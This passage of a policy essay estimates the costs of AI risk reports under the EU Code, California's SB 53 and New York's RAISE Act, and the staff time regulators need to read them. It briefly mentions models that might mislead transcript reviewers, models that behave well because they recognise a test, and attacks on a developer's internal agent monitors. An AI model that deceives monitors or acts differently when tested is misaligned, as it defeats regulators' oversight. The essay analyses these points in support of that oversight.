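Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the first-year hours, which came to 280, 380 and 1,140. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* applied the same method to New York's law and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, or roughly half to one and a half full-time jobs. These are guesses, because the chatbots used the bill as it stood before the 2026 amendment and had no records of actual compliance costs. Even the highest estimate is far below the 22,000 hours a year that a large bank spends on the Federal Reserve's loan forms. At $150 an hour, it comes to about $420,000, less than a tenth of 1% of the revenue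 of the smallest developer that counts as large.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) estimates what California's law would cost the state but not what it would cost developers. It quotes supporters who called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, or add up to 17% to development costs. Neither figure isolates the cost of the Model Report, and they can't both describe a frontier developer, since 17% of a €100 million project would be €17 million.

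Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record. Rinehart describes a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 such estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on an analyst's judgement and seldom checked it afterwards. A regulator would do better to ask which tasks a reporting rule adds to a developer's existing work.

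### Testing and writing up

A developer has to test a model to find out whether it is safe to release, so most of the cost of testing is a safety cost, not a reporting cost. The tests are often cheap. *SWE-bench Verified* measures whether an AI agent can fix faults in real software, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median price of a run at $163. Running one agent on eight such benchmarks costs about $800. The price ranges from 8 cents to $32 per task depending on the model, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a full run now costs thousands of dollars for some models. On a test of physical tasks cited in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), each attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $27.10 on average.

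If Model M's developer runs 40 evaluations ten times each, at $1,000 a run, the tests cost $400,000. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, experts think a training run at California's threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. If it costs $80 million, the tests add 0.5% to that cost. Uplift studies and expert red-teaming cost more because the developer has to pay people for weeks of work, but a large company can't plausibly object that running a benchmark ten times is too expensive.

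Outsiders can afford to run at least part of some evaluations. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) explains that contributors to a public collection of evaluations often check their work on a random subset of the questions, spending at most $100. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a way to save money by stopping an agent's run once its outcome is predictable. A regulator should want to know if a developer has stopped runs early, because the transcripts won't show what the agent would have done next.

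Here is how the staff time for Model M's report might divide, with invented figures:

| Work | Hours | Would the developer do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and running the tests | 6,000 | Yes, if it takes the risks seriously |
| Writing up methods and results | 300 | Partly |
| Drawing and labelling random samples | 100 | No |
| Legal and security review | 400 | Partly |
| Answering the regulator's questions | 200 | No |

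The rule adds at most 1,000 hours of reporting work to the 6,000 hours of testing. Counting the testing as part of reporting would raise the figure to 7,000 hours, and leaving out the lawyers' time would lower it to 300.

If a rule requires tests that the developer would otherwise have skipped, running them becomes part of the work of reporting. Charnock and colleagues concede that regularly benchmarking internal models could be a burden, because complex agent tests are hard to run reliably. But they point out that developers already publish such scores when they release a model.

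Reporting to several regulators can also add to the time developers spend writing. If four regulators required the same results in four different formats, the 300 hours could become 1,200 without anyone learning more. Bommasani and colleagues called harmonising state rules critical to reducing the burden on developers.

### Small developers

An extra 1,000 hours is half of one person's working year. That is 0.01% of the staff time at a company with 5,000 employees and 5% at a company with ten. California avoids most of this extra burden on small companies by asking companies below its revenue threshold for only a limited report.

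The EU has no revenue threshold, and its compute threshold is ten times lower. At the same price per operation, a training run at the EU's threshold would cost less than $10 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. If the run cost $8 million, the $400,000 test programme would add 5% to that cost, and the report would add more.

The Code lets small companies cut detail. A regulator could instead supply a template and run some of the standard tests itself. This would spare the companies much of the work without losing the evidence, but that work would fall to an agency that may also be short of staff.

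### Who reads the reports

The agencies that receive these reports are mostly very small:

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety in June 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 2 positions proposed for SB 53 | $618,000 a year |
| California Department of Justice | 8 positions proposed for SB 53 | $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million |
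| New York's AI office | First full-time hire announced in September 2026 | Charged to large developers |

The California figures come from the governor's proposed 2026–27 budget, as described in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The two positions at the Office of Emergency Services would set up channels for companies to report incidents and submit their internal-use summaries. The proposal doesn't mention staff to analyse the summaries. For comparison, the same budget includes three positions and $668,000 for the Office to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations.

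A small office can still have good people. One contributor to the Carnegie report on SB 53 now works at the Office of Emergency Services. But two people would have to cover biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and also handle incidents.

New York's office is at an earlier stage. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the hire a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. The office has since opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general has created a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

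Current staffing figures for CAISI, the federal testing body, are hard to find. Its size would matter under OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, which would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. Understaffing could therefore lead to models being released without a completed evaluation.

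### How long the reading takes

Suppose a regulator receives reports on 30 models in a year. Each covers 40 evaluations, with the five random samples per evaluation that the EU's Code requires, and an expert needs 20 minutes to check a sample against the method and the scoring rules:

> 30 models × 40 evaluations × 5 samples = 6,000 samples
>
> 6,000 samples × 20 minutes = 2,000 hours

Reading every sample would be about one full-time job. The AI Office's 40 safety staff work some 80,000 hours a year, so it would take 2.5% of their time, while California's two officials would need half of theirs. But no single expert could do it all, because someone who can mark virology answers usually can't judge a cyberattack.

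The sum assumes short questions and answers. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, reading files, running commands and revising its plan. If a transcript has 400 steps and each takes 30 seconds to follow, a person needs 200 minutes to read it, ten times as long as an ordinary sample. Suppose ten of the 40 evaluations use agents:

| | Samples | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evaluations | 4,500 | 20 minutes | 1,500 hours |
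| Agent evaluations | 1,500 | 200 minutes | 5,000 hours |

The workload rises to 6,500 hours, or more than three full-time jobs, and would reach 20,000 hours if every evaluation used agents. Agents can now work on one task for a day or more, so 400 steps may be an underestimate.

Reading 299 samples from every evaluation, enough to catch most flaws that affect 1% of answers, would take about 120,000 hours even at 20 minutes per sample. That is about a year's work for 60 people. The AI Office could read that many for a few evaluations, but not for all of them.

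### What AI reviewers can do

A regulator could have an AI model read the transcripts first and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose 30 of the 1,500 agent transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, and the model flags 90% of these and 5% of the other 1,470. It would flag about 100 transcripts, which people could read in 335 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all 1,500.

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) warns that using a model to check every step of an agent's work takes a lot of computing power, and that evaluations can easily consume 10% to 15% of an organisation's spending on language models. That is a serious cost for a company that checks its agents continuously, but a regulator with 1,500 transcripts would pay only $7,500 if each review cost $5, much less than it would save in salaries.

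The three transcripts that the reviewer missed are a bigger worry. If officials also read 100 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, they have only about a 20% chance of finding any of the three. They could measure the reviewer's accuracy better by planting transcripts with known misbehaviour and counting how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer from the same developer might share the tested model's blind spots, and a capable model might write its transcript in a way that misleads whoever checks it.

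People miss things too, as peralice did on first reading Fable 5.2's account of its work. AI reviewers are well suited to routine checks, such as comparing the numbers in a model's summary with those in its code. But no reviewer, human or AI, can find a run that the developer left out of the file, or tell from a transcript alone whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Even if a reviewer marks all 6,000 samples correctly, someone still has to decide how much risk the public should accept.

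### Secrets, leaks and candour

Besides taking time to prepare, detailed reports can reveal sensitive information. Rivals could learn a company's plans from its compute figures, and attackers could learn from its safety findings. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A regulator would want to know about these weaknesses at once, but if a public report had described them before Anthropic fixed them, any reader could have exploited them.

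The usual answer is a public summary with a confidential annex. Model M's developer could publish the 46% score, the 50% limit, the number of runs and the experts' average, and put the questions and sample answers in the annex. If the developer marked each gap in the public text with the number of the matching annex passage, readers would know what kind of material was missing. The regulator or an auditor would check that the summary was fair.

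Developers will want to move as much as possible into the annex. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments to SB 53 took risk assessments for internal models out of the public disclosure rules and replaced them with confidential summaries. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also keeps unpaid critics from examining the assessments. Researchers could compare three companies' biological tests in 2025 only because the companies had published them. California has two officials reading the summaries, so those critics would be hard to replace.

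Each agency that holds an annex also adds a chance of a leak. If five agencies each have an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%. Sharing reports between states, as Narayan proposed, would help small offices pool their experts, but each extra copy would need the same protection. Agencies could read the most hazardous files on the developer's own computers instead of keeping copies, but the work would be slower and they would depend somewhat on the company they are checking.

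Confidentiality does less to encourage candour, because a court might later see a report that the public can't. A developer that writes down a doubt creates evidence that it knew of a danger. If an engineer wrote "We don't trust this test, because the model may have recognised it as a test," a cautious lawyer would want to delete the sentence, although it may be the most useful one in the report. Nobody can count such deletions, so the size of the problem is unknown.

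A law could reduce the pressure by barring the state from using an honest statement of doubt as its only proof of a violation, while keeping the penalties for lies and omissions. SB 53 offers a weaker protection for reasonable statements made in good faith, which applies when a statement turns out to be false but doesn't cover admissions that turn out to be true. If the protection were too broad, a company could admit a serious danger, release the model anyway and escape the consequences.

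### Three ways to limit the load

A regulator can ask for more detail where the risk is higher. Suppose six of the 30 models are near or above a threshold and their developers file the full set of samples, while developers of the other 24 file samples from only five evaluations per model. At 20 minutes a sample, reading them all would take 600 hours instead of 2,000. EMA's pilot recommended a similar approach for drugs.

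However, a model's group usually depends on the developer's own tests. A dangerous model that scores low because its testers made little effort will need only a less detailed report, without the detail that would have exposed the weak test. The regulator could require full reports on three of the 24 low-risk models, chosen at random. A wrongly classified model would then have a one-in-eight chance of being picked, which might deter a developer if the penalty were severe.

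Another option is to require a short report and have the developer keep the full records, so that officials can request only what they intend to read. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's incidents worked this way. In the invented example, the regulator could use its 2,000 hours to review 50 samples from each of 120 evaluations instead of five from each of 1,200.

Whether asking for samples on request finds more flaws than a fixed sample depends on how well officials choose what to ask for. If a flaw affects 10% of the answers in one evaluation, five samples from every evaluation have a 41% chance of revealing it. Fifty samples would almost certainly reveal it, but only if the regulator picked that evaluation. If it picked at random, its overall chance would be about 10%. Asking on request therefore works better only if officials pick the right evaluation at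 least 41% of the time. To do that, they need a short report with enough detail to raise suspicion. They also need the legal power to ask, which California's Office of Emergency Services lacks, and the will to use it. JPMorgan's supervisors had the power but didn't ask why the traders' value-at-risk had halved.

The last option borrows the idea of materiality from American securities law. A publicly traded company must disclose a fact if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, a test the Supreme Court set out in *TSC v. Northway*. For events that may never happen, the Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* that materiality depends on both probability and magnitude. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, apply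 this test to AI. They would model the requirement on the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks, under which companies report material incidents within four business days and describe each year how they manage the risk. They think the rule has made disclosures faster and easier to compare.

In a risk report, "material" would mean important to a careful regulator rather than to an investor. A misprint that changed Model M's score from 46% to 47% would not be material, but the 14 refusals would be, because leaving them out raises the score to 53%, which is over the limit. A one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100,000 people would also be material, because it amounts to ten expected deaths. The change from investor to regulator matters here because a company can't lose more than it is worth, so a disaster that would bankrupt it is no more material to its investors if it kills a million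 people than if it kills a thousand.

A materiality standard covers dangers no official thought to list, but it lets the developer decide what counts, and companies have used that freedom to say very little about AI. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, but academic researchers, and SEC staff in their letters, found many such disclosures thin or formulaic. The 7,856 urgent filings about AI in Strauss and colleagues' own dataset dealt almost entirely with commercial matters such as partnerships and licences. Many companies may have had no serious AI incident to report, which may explain some of the silence.

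Heavy penalties for omissions could lead developers to report everything as a precaution, as drug companies did with their safety notices. A materiality test therefore works better alongside a fixed list than in place of one. The EU's Code already combines the two by requiring both random samples and any transcript that is material to a risk.
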